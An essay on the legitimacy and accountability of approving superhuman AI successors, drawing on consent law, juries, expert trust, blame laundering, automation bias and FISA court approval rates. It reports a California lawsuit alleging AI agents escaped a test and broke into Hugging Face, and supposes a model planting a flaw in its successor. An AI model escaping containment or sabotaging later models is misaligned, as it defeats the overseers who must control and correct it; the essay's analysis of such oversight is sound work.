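Legislators also approve things they could not do themselves. In February 2015, the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses a small amount of a third person's DNA to spare children from inherited disease. Few MPs could have explained the laboratory work in detail. But they could find out which diseases the treatment was meant to prevent, what alternatives families had and what the scientific panels had concluded. They knew the fertility regulator would decide on each case.

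In both examples, people need to know what is at stake, what the alternatives are, who vouches for the proposal and whether anyone can undo the choice. The table compares what legislators could know in 2015 with what people can know now about a superhuman successor.

| | Mitochondrial donation | A superhuman successor |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Serious disease in some children, and possible side effects | Possibly everyone's lives, with no agreement on the probability |
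| Alternatives | Donor eggs, adoption or having no children | Keeping the current model, allowing narrower uses or waiting |
| Who vouches | Scientific panels and a regulator outside the clinics | Mostly the builder, with a few outside evaluators |
| Undoing the choice | Parliament can stop new treatments, but girls already born may pass on the donor's mitochondria | Possible while people can still switch the successor off and manage without it |

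The disagreement about probability does not rule out legitimate approval. A volunteer can consent to the first human trial of a drug whose dangers nobody knows, as long as the researchers admit that nobody knows them. By the same reasoning, people could knowingly authorise a successor that nobody understood, as long as they knew they were taking a gamble of unknown size. Hiding that from them would do more to invalidate their approval than their ignorance of the successor would.

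The comparison with drug trials is limited, though, because volunteers mainly risk their own health and can leave whenever they like. Lazar argues that people must be able to withdraw authorisation, just as they can withdraw consent, and so must be able to tell whether it is still in force. If a successor became impossible to switch off, it would keep running even after people changed their minds. Approval that can't be withdrawn is therefore suspect even if everyone who gave it fully understood what they were approving.

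### Cases too complex for a jury

Juries give the sceptic a better example. In the 1970s, two American companies accused Japanese television makers of conspiring for decades to drive them out of business with artificially low prices. The two sides produced millions of documents and more than 100,000 pages of testimony, and the court expected the trial to last a year. In 1980, in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the constitutional right to a jury does not extend to a case too complex for jurors to decide rationally, with a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law. The court reasoned that letting jurors decide such a case would deny the parties due process.

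Another federal appeals court had rejected this "complexity exception" a year earlier, in a securities case. It doubted that any case was beyond a jury's abilities, and it saw no proof that a single judge would do better. The Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement.

Courts can reasonably expect jurors to understand more than hospitals expect of patients. Jurors decide what happened, and the parties have to live with the answer, whereas a patient decides whether to accept a risk. Jurors who can't follow the evidence can only guess at the verdict, even if they are sincere.

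Approving a successor involves both kinds of decision. Reviewers who declare it safe enough are giving a verdict, and they need to understand the evidence for that verdict. Representatives who accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf are doing something more like consenting, which requires knowing the four things in the table. The second premise is therefore about right for the verdict but too demanding for the consent.

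The securities court also doubted that taking a case away from a jury helps unless someone else can decide it better. Perhaps no one can better judge a superhuman successor, in which case replacing ordinary reviewers with brilliant ones won't produce a sound verdict.

### Trusting people who know more

The sceptic has a good reply to the comparison with patients and legislators. They can do without technical knowledge because independent experts have it, and others can check those experts' track records. If no expert understands the successor, the public has no one to rely on.

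The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else has that evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. No single person understood the whole result, but each part was understood by someone.

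Most complicated technology, such as an airliner, is not understood by any one person, which weakens the third premise. The sceptic therefore has to show more than that no individual understands a successor. The new difficulty arises when AI systems have designed some part of a successor that no human can follow. People then have no human expert to trust about that part, and whether other AI systems can fill that role depends on whether people have grounds to trust them.

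Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence. A novice can watch the experts argue, count how many other experts agree with each, look at what other experts think of their qualifications, consider their interests and check their track records. He thought that track records might be the best evidence, because someone who can't calculate an eclipse can still see whether it happens at the predicted time.

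Safety experts can make a few checkable predictions about a successor, such as how many planted faults the staff will catch. They can't build a track record on whether a superhuman model will cause a disaster years later. Outsiders have other evidence about which experts to trust, which is weak but has some value. They can read METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports and see how the company answers them, although the side that argues better may not judge risk better. They can take into account that the company's staff gain from a release. They can also count the experts who agree, but Goldman warned that nine more experts add little if they would have repeated whatever the first one said. Evaluators who all work from the same company report are at some risk of this.

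Lazar considers why patients might sensibly choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Researchers can test the treatment in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to get well. He points out that these conditions often don't hold when someone uses a computer system to exercise power over others. A superhuman successor falls far short of the first condition, because there is only one world and a randomised trial would need many.

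The sceptic's reply is therefore strong against approval that gives a successor wide powers all at once. It is weaker against approval for one limited use, because people can build up a record of the successor's performance before they allow more.

### How much explanation people are owed

Recent reporting supports the third premise. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. But not all of the public's ignorance comes from the technology. Lazar attributes the opacity of computer systems to secrecy, complexity and the strange internal workings of machine learning. Secrecy is at least partly a choice, and readers of METR's assessment would have understood more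 if Anthropic had redacted less of it.

The legal philosopher John Danaher sets a standard of understanding that most people will never meet. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and comprehend them. In his view, relying on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces both participation and comprehension.

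He discusses an algorithm that selects people for tax audits. In his view, citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they don't need to know every detail. Knowing that it picks those most likely to be evading tax isn't enough. Lazar's standard is instead that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to tell whether those in power are acting within the rules and have the right to decide. For that, people need to know which rules and evidence produced a decision and who made it, but they don't need a technical account of how the model works.

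Both philosophers mainly discuss systems that make decisions about people. Approving a successor is a decision that people make about a system, so reviewers may be able to explain the approval even though they cannot explain the successor. They might list the tests it passed, report that two of the five outside experts objected and why, and describe the expected benefit that led them to accept the risk. A citizen could examine and dispute every part of that statement, so it would come close to satisfying both standards.

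If an AI system wrote the assessment and the reviewers signed because the system recommended approval, their approval would be as opaque as the successor, and Danaher's objection would apply in full.

His example of an Amazon warehouse shows how dependence on a system can grow even when everybody knows its purpose. An algorithm stores products wherever there is free shelf space, which saves room and time. The workers know why it does this, but they can't find anything without it. Amazon could easily have dropped the system on the first day, but once the shelves were full, it would have had to sort the whole warehouse before doing so. A public that approved one successor after another might similarly keep the right to withdraw its approval long after it had lost any practical way to do it.

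Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so a loss of comprehension has to be weighed against what people gain from using algorithms. He does not conclude that governments should give them up. Lazar likewise holds that legitimacy comes in degrees. If they are right, the sceptic's conclusion is too absolute. Approving a successor that people poorly understand may be less legitimate than approving one they understand well, but still much better than asking nobody.

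### Knowing better and having the right to decide

If ordinary people understand so little, one could argue that those who understand most should decide. The philosopher David Estlund has examined this argument, which Danaher sets out in steps. There are standards for judging the outcomes of public decisions, and some people know better than others how to meet them. Decisions are therefore more likely to turn out well if those people make them. If a decision's legitimacy depends on good outcomes, those people should have authority. Estlund calls their rule epistocracy.

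In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but treats it as a fallacy to conclude that their expertise gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet. Estlund argues that those who exercise power need a justification that the people under it can understand and reasonably accept, and that people can reasonably reject "we know better than you".

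If superior knowledge gave someone the right to decide, a superhuman successor would have the best claim to approve its own release. Most people who want to leave the decision to a company's experts would presumably reject that conclusion. They then need another reason to give the experts authority, and the obvious one is that the public, or someone acting for it, has asked the experts to decide. Lazar similarly thinks that using power wisely can strengthen a claim to authority, but that the community must still license it.

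Danaher doubts that human review can avoid rule by experts. Citizens and judges would need specialists to explain an algorithm to them, and would rarely be confident enough to contradict the explanation. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant. But in chess at the time, the strongest human players were not on the best human-computer teams, because they were too inclined to overrule the computer. Citizens with AI assistants might also get better results by deferring more, in which case they would understand no more than before.

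This is a danger for any approval gate, but depending on experts for facts is different from letting them choose the goal. In 2015, members of parliament relied on scientists to tell them how safe mitochondrial donation was likely to be. They decided for themselves whether sparing some children from disease was worth the remaining risk, a question that no scientist was better qualified to decide for the country.

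### Who should ratify a successor

At present, a chief executive usually gives the approval. He can get information quickly and may understand the model better than any minister, but nobody outside the company gave him authority to accept a risk on their behalf. A board can correct his mistakes, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less tied to the company's profits, but the public did not choose the members of either body. Approval by the board or the trust could be careful and correct and still fail to satisfy the first premise.

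Lazar wants every decision to be traceable to the person who made it, then to whoever authorised that person, and finally to the people as a whole. An elected government can provide this. It can also protect trade secrets, because a company can explain itself to representatives in private, as Lazar thinks armed forces should. But if the United States approved a successor that endangered everyone, about 96% of the world's population would have had no say.

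On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and said that elected governments must shape AI's future. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants in an international agreement: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should tell governments and the public about the risks, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good.

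The first three guardrails correspond closely to whether people can undo a choice, what is at stake and who vouches for it, but the guardrails don't cover alternatives. A public told the risks of a successor but not what would happen if nobody built it would be like Nadine Montgomery if her doctor had mentioned the danger but not the option of a caesarean.

Taken literally, Burnham's word "always" would also forbid a government to authorise a successor that people could not later control, even if most voters wanted it. This fits the requirement that people be able to withdraw their authorisation. But a government could keep an off switch for a system it did not understand and never know when to use it. That is why the guardrail that people be able to tell when something is wrong is the most important and the hardest to satisfy.

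A month earlier, Pope Leo XIV had told a Vatican meeting of AI researchers that people are responsible for guiding and changing the uses of AI and, when necessary, refusing them (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*). He considers a reliable system that serves people more valuable than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity", in the translation quoted by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

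He asked for "effective, informed and responsible" human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. The word "informed" brings him close to the second premise, although he did not say how much the overseers must know and was not speaking specifically about approving new models. He emphasizes international institutions more than Burnham does. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he wants people to be able to examine decisions about AI development, challenge them and obtain remedies for harm. The other 96% would need such institutions, and for now they have none that could stop an American company.

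The public could also decide more directly. A referendum would give the result great authority, but most voters would have little time to study the question. Another option is to pick ordinary people at random, as for a jury, and give them several weeks with experts from all sides. If 60% of the public would refuse a successor given the same information and time, a majority of a random panel of 99 people would refuse it about 98% of the time. The panel's members still couldn't judge the engineering, and whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing could sway them. But they could decide whether a risk was worth taking, because that doesn't require engineering knowledge.

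The 2015 law could be a model for dividing the work between legislators and experts. Parliament permitted one kind of treatment for a particular purpose and left the regulator to judge each case. Legislators could similarly decide how much risk from successors the public will accept, for which uses and under whose supervision. An expert body would then judge whether a particular successor stayed within those limits. The legislators would not need to understand the successor, but the expert body would need to understand it well enough to judge soundly.

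If the experts could not do so, they would have to tell the legislators, who could refuse or openly accept a risk that nobody had been able to measure. A parliament would have more right to accept that risk than a chief executive who had seen better evidence, although its decision might well be worse.

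## Who answers for an approval, and when a signature only moves blame

Voters can remove a government that took a risk on their behalf and lost, but they cannot remove the people who approve an AI successor inside a company. Outsiders can see from a signature whom to ask for an explanation. The signer is accountable, however, only if she could have known what was wrong, could have refused, and will bear consequences if she chose badly.

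An engineer who inspects a bridge normally meets all three conditions. She knows how to find a crack, the bridge stays closed until she signs, and she can lose her licence. Reviewers of an AI successor meet these conditions less well the further its abilities exceed their own.

### How each condition weakens

Courts usually judge a professional by what a competent person in the same job would have noticed. By that standard, a reviewer isn't careless for missing a fault that no human reviewer could have found. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks reviewers already face this problem with ordinary AI systems. When a model draws on thousands of pieces of data, she says, a person can't sift through them all to see whether its answer is wrong.

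If a reviewer knows she can't check the successor and signs anyway, she can answer for taking that risk, but not for missing the fault.

The power to refuse also weakens. A safety officer can delay a successor but probably can't stop it if the chief executive can quickly replace the officer. The chief executive can stop it, but gives up more by refusing as successors become more valuable. Refusal is still possible, so that loss is a poor excuse for approving.

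Liability deters less when the possible harm is larger than the responsible party could pay for. Suppose approving a successor would earn a company $10 billion and carry a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would refuse. But a company worth $500 billion can lose only that much, so its expected bill is $5 billion and it gains by approving. An individual reviewer could pay an even smaller share of the damage.

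The model that causes an accident may also have inherited its flaw from an earlier model. Suppose a model approved in March plants a flaw in the June model, which passes it on to the September model. If the September model then causes an accident, its reviewers can blame the March reviewers, who can reply that the June and September reviewers had the chance to catch the flaw.

### Answering for the procedure

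A signer who can't vouch for the successor may still be able to vouch for how it was examined. She can find out whether the tests took place, whether anyone objected, and whether the company met the standard of evidence it set beforehand. People could fairly blame the Nimrod aircraft's independent adviser for supporting the sign-off without reading the reports, whether or not reading them would have revealed the fire hazard.

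American company law works partly this way. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify personally that, as far as they know, their company's financial reports contain nothing untrue, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

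Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said they had kept the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

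If the law punishes only people who knew a statement was false, it gives signers a reason not to find out. Scrushy's jury had to decide whether he was in fact ignorant. With a superhuman successor, the reviewers' ignorance would be genuine and easy to prove. A useful rule would therefore punish reviewers for signing without taking specific steps, such as reading the objections or having someone rerun a sample of the tests. Outsiders could verify that those steps were taken without understanding the successor.

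A reviewer could follow such a rule perfectly and still approve a disastrous model. She would then owe the public an explanation but might not deserve punishment, and blame for the weak procedure would fall on whoever designed it.

### When a signature is worse than none

Critics of human sign-off think a powerless approver is worse than useless, because the approver makes a decision look considered and draws blame away from the builder (*laundering*). They think the public would be safer with no approval step at all.

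A signature that shifts blame can make an accident more likely. Suppose a builder faces a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it 100, and a precaution costing 3 would halve that chance. The precaution saves the builder 5 on average, so the builder takes it. Now suppose a reviewer's signature would let the builder shift half of the blame to the reviewer. An accident would then cost the builder only 50, and the precaution would save it only 2.5 on average. The builder would skip the precaution, leaving the chance of an accident at 10% instead of 5%.

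This depends on the reviewer being powerless. If she could hold the successor back, she would insist on the precaution, because half of the blame would fall on her. So it may be sensible to move blame to someone who can prevent the harm.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who take the blame without having the power. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for the aircraft even while software is flying it.

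The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows both the strength and the limits of the idea. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

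Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone when she could have watched the road and braked. A reviewer of a superhuman successor might pay close attention for months and still have no chance of seeing the danger, and so would be a clearer example of a crumple zone than Vasquez.

### The evidence on deference

Evidence that people are poor at correcting machines strengthens the charge that their approval only moves blame. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight with research on how people behave. He concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, so the policies give the public false security and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

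He cites London police who judged a face-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match. The three companies that supplied the technology all blamed the police. The police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief and the suppliers had put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time, but they avoided most of the blame.

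People don't always defer, though. Green also reports that American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. People are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they both accept bad advice and reject good advice. Explanations may not help, since in several experiments they made people more willing to trust incorrect recommendations.

Defenders of the policies could hope that experts would do better than police officers and students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

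| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers erred more often than not. There were few of them, so the exact size of their advantage is uncertain. The readers worked alone, while reviewers of a successor would have colleagues to argue with and much more time.

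The radiologists' task was easier in another respect, because reading mammograms was already their job. Reviewers of a superhuman successor would have no comparable skill. Green thinks that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and that it makes little sense to adopt a machine because it outperforms people and then rely on those people to correct it.

One remedy he considers promising is to make people commit to a preliminary answer before they see the machine's. Reviewers of a successor could write down their own conclusions from the raw test results before they open an AI-written summary. They would at least find out how often the summary changed their minds.

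Green's evidence is about people who oversee individual decisions, such as whom to arrest or detain. Approving a successor is a decision about whether to use a system at all, and for that kind of decision he recommends something close to an approval gate. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, give evidence that any human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. His paper is therefore a better argument against asking employees to catch a successor's mistakes one by one than against requiring approval beforehand. But he assumes the agency can test the algorithm rigorously, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a superhuman successor.

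### Other jobs for the person who signs

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, answers the critics by pointing out that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person can play. The person may also take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or accept responsibility for it. The remaining roles are to represent human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, and help users deal with the machine.

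These roles need different abilities. Almost anyone can slow a successor down, but a reviewer must understand the evidence to give reasons for approving it, and she needs the power to refuse before she can fairly accept responsibility. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role they intend and make sure the person can perform it.

A company launders blame when it gives a reviewer one job and tells the public she is doing another. For example, it might employ her to delay each successor by two weeks. This deceives nobody if the company says so, but if it presents her signature as proof that an expert found the successor safe, it is claiming a benefit she can't provide.

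Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies can use the people involved with an automated system as shields against liability. Her main example is Tesla, whose manuals tell drivers to stay alert and take over at once if the car's driving software goes wrong. When drivers or their families sued after crashes, the company blamed the driver's inattention, and Tschider found that this defense had defeated most of the lawsuits.

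The strategy has since become less reliable. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a crash that killed a young woman after a driver using Tesla's Autopilot looked away to pick up his phone. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver, but still put one third on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Tschider wants legislation to make this the normal result by moving liability from people in the loop, who take part in a particular decision, to people outside it, who design, test and govern the system. For example, liability would move from an engineer who approves a successor's changes to some code to the chief executive who approved the successor for internal use.

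This would deal with the half of laundering that concerns blame. If the builder had to pay the full cost of an accident no matter who signed, it would take the precaution in the example above. Injured people would also no longer have to prove which part of an inscrutable system had failed, one of the obstacles Tschider describes. But a company can't pay for damage beyond its means, and its executives may not mind a penalty that falls mostly on shareholders. Liability for the builder therefore works better alongside personal duties for the people who sign than in place of them.

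### How courts recognise a nominal review

Under European data protection law, an employee's routine signature does not stop a decision from counting as automated. The EU's 2018 guidance requires oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. The company said a team of specialists had looked at the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown how qualified the employees were or what they knew, and the judges thought the employees' part amounted to little more than a symbolic act. The court ordered Uber to tell drivers more about how it had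 reached the decisions.

The burden of proof decided this case. The drivers couldn't know what had happened in Uber's offices, so the court expected the company to show that its employees' review was real. A similar rule for AI successors would require the builder to show who its reviewers were, what they had read and whether they could have refused approval. These facts are much easier to establish than whether the successor was safe.

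SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans, and it argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that the score itself can count as an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily, which makes the agency answerable too. By analogy, a company whose AI system recommends approval couldn't escape responsibility by having an outside panel sign whatever the system recommended.

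American courts have sometimes asked whether a program changed the decision, whereas the Amsterdam judges ruled against Uber because the people involved seemed to have added nothing. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a program that predicts whether defendants will commit more crimes, as long as the judges kept their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green objects that there is no reason to use a program that can't change any decision.

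### Whom California is suing

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness.

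The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI understood how the agents worked. It alleges that the company knew they behaved unpredictably, missed or ignored signs that they had already escaped, and broke its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims still have to hold up in court, but they concern failures of procedure, and people can be held responsible for those even if they cannot understand the models.

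OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, tugboat owners who had lost two barges in a storm pointed out that few tugs carried the radios that would have warned their crews. The American judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

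California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group and "Does 1–100", a placeholder for defendants it may name later. It wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices the state calls risky. If California wins, the organisation will pay, and so far no one who authorised the tests has to answer in court. By contrast, a suit the Florida Attorney General filed in June over other harms asks a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

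California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Since the agents escaped during testing, a review just before release would have come too late, so someone has to answer for the decision to run the test.

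### Whom the White House Accord makes answerable

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

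Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each participating AI company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

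The safety team will answer to the company, and in practice an auditor that the company chooses and pays will too. None of the five commitments gives the auditor power to hold a model back, but a company could mention the audit whenever anyone questioned a release. If the model then caused harm, the auditor could easily get some of the blame for a decision it hadn't made.

Liability doesn't guarantee that an auditor is independent. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts and earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The scandal destroyed the firm in 2002, but the threat of ruin had not made it strict enough. An auditor of AI systems would be more independent if a public body chose it and its fees came from a levy on all AI companies.

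The board committee comes closest to making someone answerable, because its members can question the company's executives and have a duty, though mainly to the company and its shareholders. However, the companies have promised only to aim for a meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

The promises could still gain legal force indirectly. Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and didn't follow its own policies. If a company publishes minimum standards and then ignores them, a state could use the standards against it in the same way. A company could most easily protect itself by promising very little, which is a good reason for legislators to set the minimum themselves.

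## What near-universal approval rates show, from the FISA court to corporate boards

The auditors and board committees that AI companies promised in the White House Accord have no record yet. Their decisions will probably be mostly approvals, and critics will call that proof of a rubber stamp. People have argued for decades about other bodies that rarely say no. The best documented is the American court that approves secret surveillance, because it publishes figures and investigators later checked some of the applications it had approved.

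### What the surveillance court does

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Donohue (2021) traces the law to years of hearings about programmes that had collected information on Americans with little or no oversight, and to a Supreme Court ruling that surveillance for domestic security needs independent judicial review. To tap a suspected spy's telephone in the United States, the FBI must show one of the court's eleven judges that there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses that telephone or is about to. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the FBI can ask to renew it.

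A FISA judge usually hears only the government, because a suspect who could contest the application would know about the wiretap. Ordinary judges approve search warrants the same way. But evidence from an ordinary wiretap often ends up in a trial, where the defendant can challenge it, and evidence from FISA surveillance rarely does. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, could name only one private party that had contested a government directive on its substance (*July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, 2013). That was Yahoo, which refused to comply with directives it received in 2007.

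His letter also describes what happens before a ruling. The government normally sends the court a proposed application at least seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The staff then pass the judge's preliminary view on to the government, which can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the matter. It files a final application only after these steps.

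### Two ways to count the same decisions

Clarke reports in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that federal agencies made 33,900 requests from 1979 to 2012 and that the judges denied eleven. This 99.97% approval rate covers only final applications, so it leaves out proposals that the government dropped after a judge's warning.

Since 2016, the annual reports have also included figures from the courts' own administrators, who base their counts on the proposals. The table adds up the yearly figures from *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a record kept by the privacy group EPIC, and official figures for 2024 and 2025.

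| Years | What the figures count | Applications | Modified | Refused in whole or part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2002 | Final applications | 15,247 | 8 | 0 |
| 2003–2015 | Final applications | 22,922 | 626 (2.7%) | 17 (0.07%) |
| 2016–2023 | Proposals too | 6,463 | 1,515 (23%) | 319 (4.9%) |
| 2024 | Proposals too | 308 | 64 (21%) | 15 (4.9%) |
| 2025 | Proposals too | 257 | 82 (32%) | 18 (7.0%) |

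The FISA court's early record looks as bad as critics say. In its first 24 years, the court rejected no application outright. In 1980 it modified one order to authorise something the government had not asked for. In 1997 it declined to approve one application as written but let the government amend it.

The jump in 2016 comes mainly from the new way of counting. The Justice Department (2026) gives both sets of figures for 2025. The old method counts final applications for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250 and modified eight. The new method starts earlier, with proposals for surveillance or physical searches. The court received 257, granted 157 (61%) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

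Withdrawals explain part of the difference. EPIC's notes record 19 withdrawn applications between 2004 and 2012. The government later resubmitted at least three of them, and the old figures counted none of the 19 as refusals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now counts an application as denied if the government withdraws it, or never finalises it, after learning that the judge would not grant it. In a partial denial, the judge allows some targets, places or methods but not others. A modification can be a shorter time limit, a narrower description of the target, or just a new duty to report back.

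The new method still misses some of the court's influence. If a judge's questions lead the FBI to add facts to an application but the order itself stays the same, the administrators count the order as granted without modification.

### Why a strict court might approve almost everything

Clarke argues that we can't judge how strict the FISA court is from its high approval rate, because the government chooses which applications to file. An application takes time, and a lawyer who keeps bringing hopeless ones to the same few judges loses their respect. A government that knows what the judges want will therefore file only applications that will pass.

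Suppose the FBI considers 1,000 wiretaps, 200 of which fall short of the legal standard. A strict court would refuse all 200. The FBI knows this, so it holds back 198 of them, misjudges the other two, and files 802 applications. The court refuses those two and approves 99.75%. Now suppose the court hardly reads the applications. The FBI files all 1,000, and the judges refuse two or three for reasons unrelated to their merits. The approval rate is about the same, but this court has authorised nearly 200 wiretaps that the strict one prevented. The approval rate doesn't show the difference because it leaves out the requests the FBI held back, which nobody outside the FBI sees.

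The effort of filing can't by itself explain so high an approval rate. If the FBI values a wiretap at ten times the effort of applying for it, it would gain by filing any application with more than a 10% chance of success, and judges would then refuse many of them. A rate above 99% requires applicants who are almost certain of approval before they file. Clarke thinks the government has this certainty, partly because it has filed so many applications and partly because the judges announce their preliminary views. The government then either strengthens a doubtful application or abandons it.

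Walton (2013) told Congress in October that 24.4% of matters submitted to the FISA court from July to September had undergone substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The official figures for 2013 show that the court refused none of 1,588 applications and modified 34, or about 2%. Walton warned that the court's exchanges with the government were mostly informal, and that it could be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. His figure has held up fairly well. Since 2016, court administrators have found that judges modify about a quarter of proposed orders, even under a narrower definition.

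It is harder to say how much the changes mattered. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor quoted by CIO, called the data "practically useless" unless one knew what sort of pushback the court had given, and he doubted that it was very forceful. Adding a reporting requirement and removing an innocent person from a list of targets would each count as one modification.

Clarke also compares the FISA court with other courts. From 1968 to 2012, judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests to search a place and tell the owner later. He uses these figures to argue against two popular explanations of the FISA court's high approval rate, that FISA sets a low standard and that Republican appointees dominate the court. The judges who rule on ordinary wiretaps apply a different standard and are more politically varied,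 yet they approve requests at nearly the same rate.

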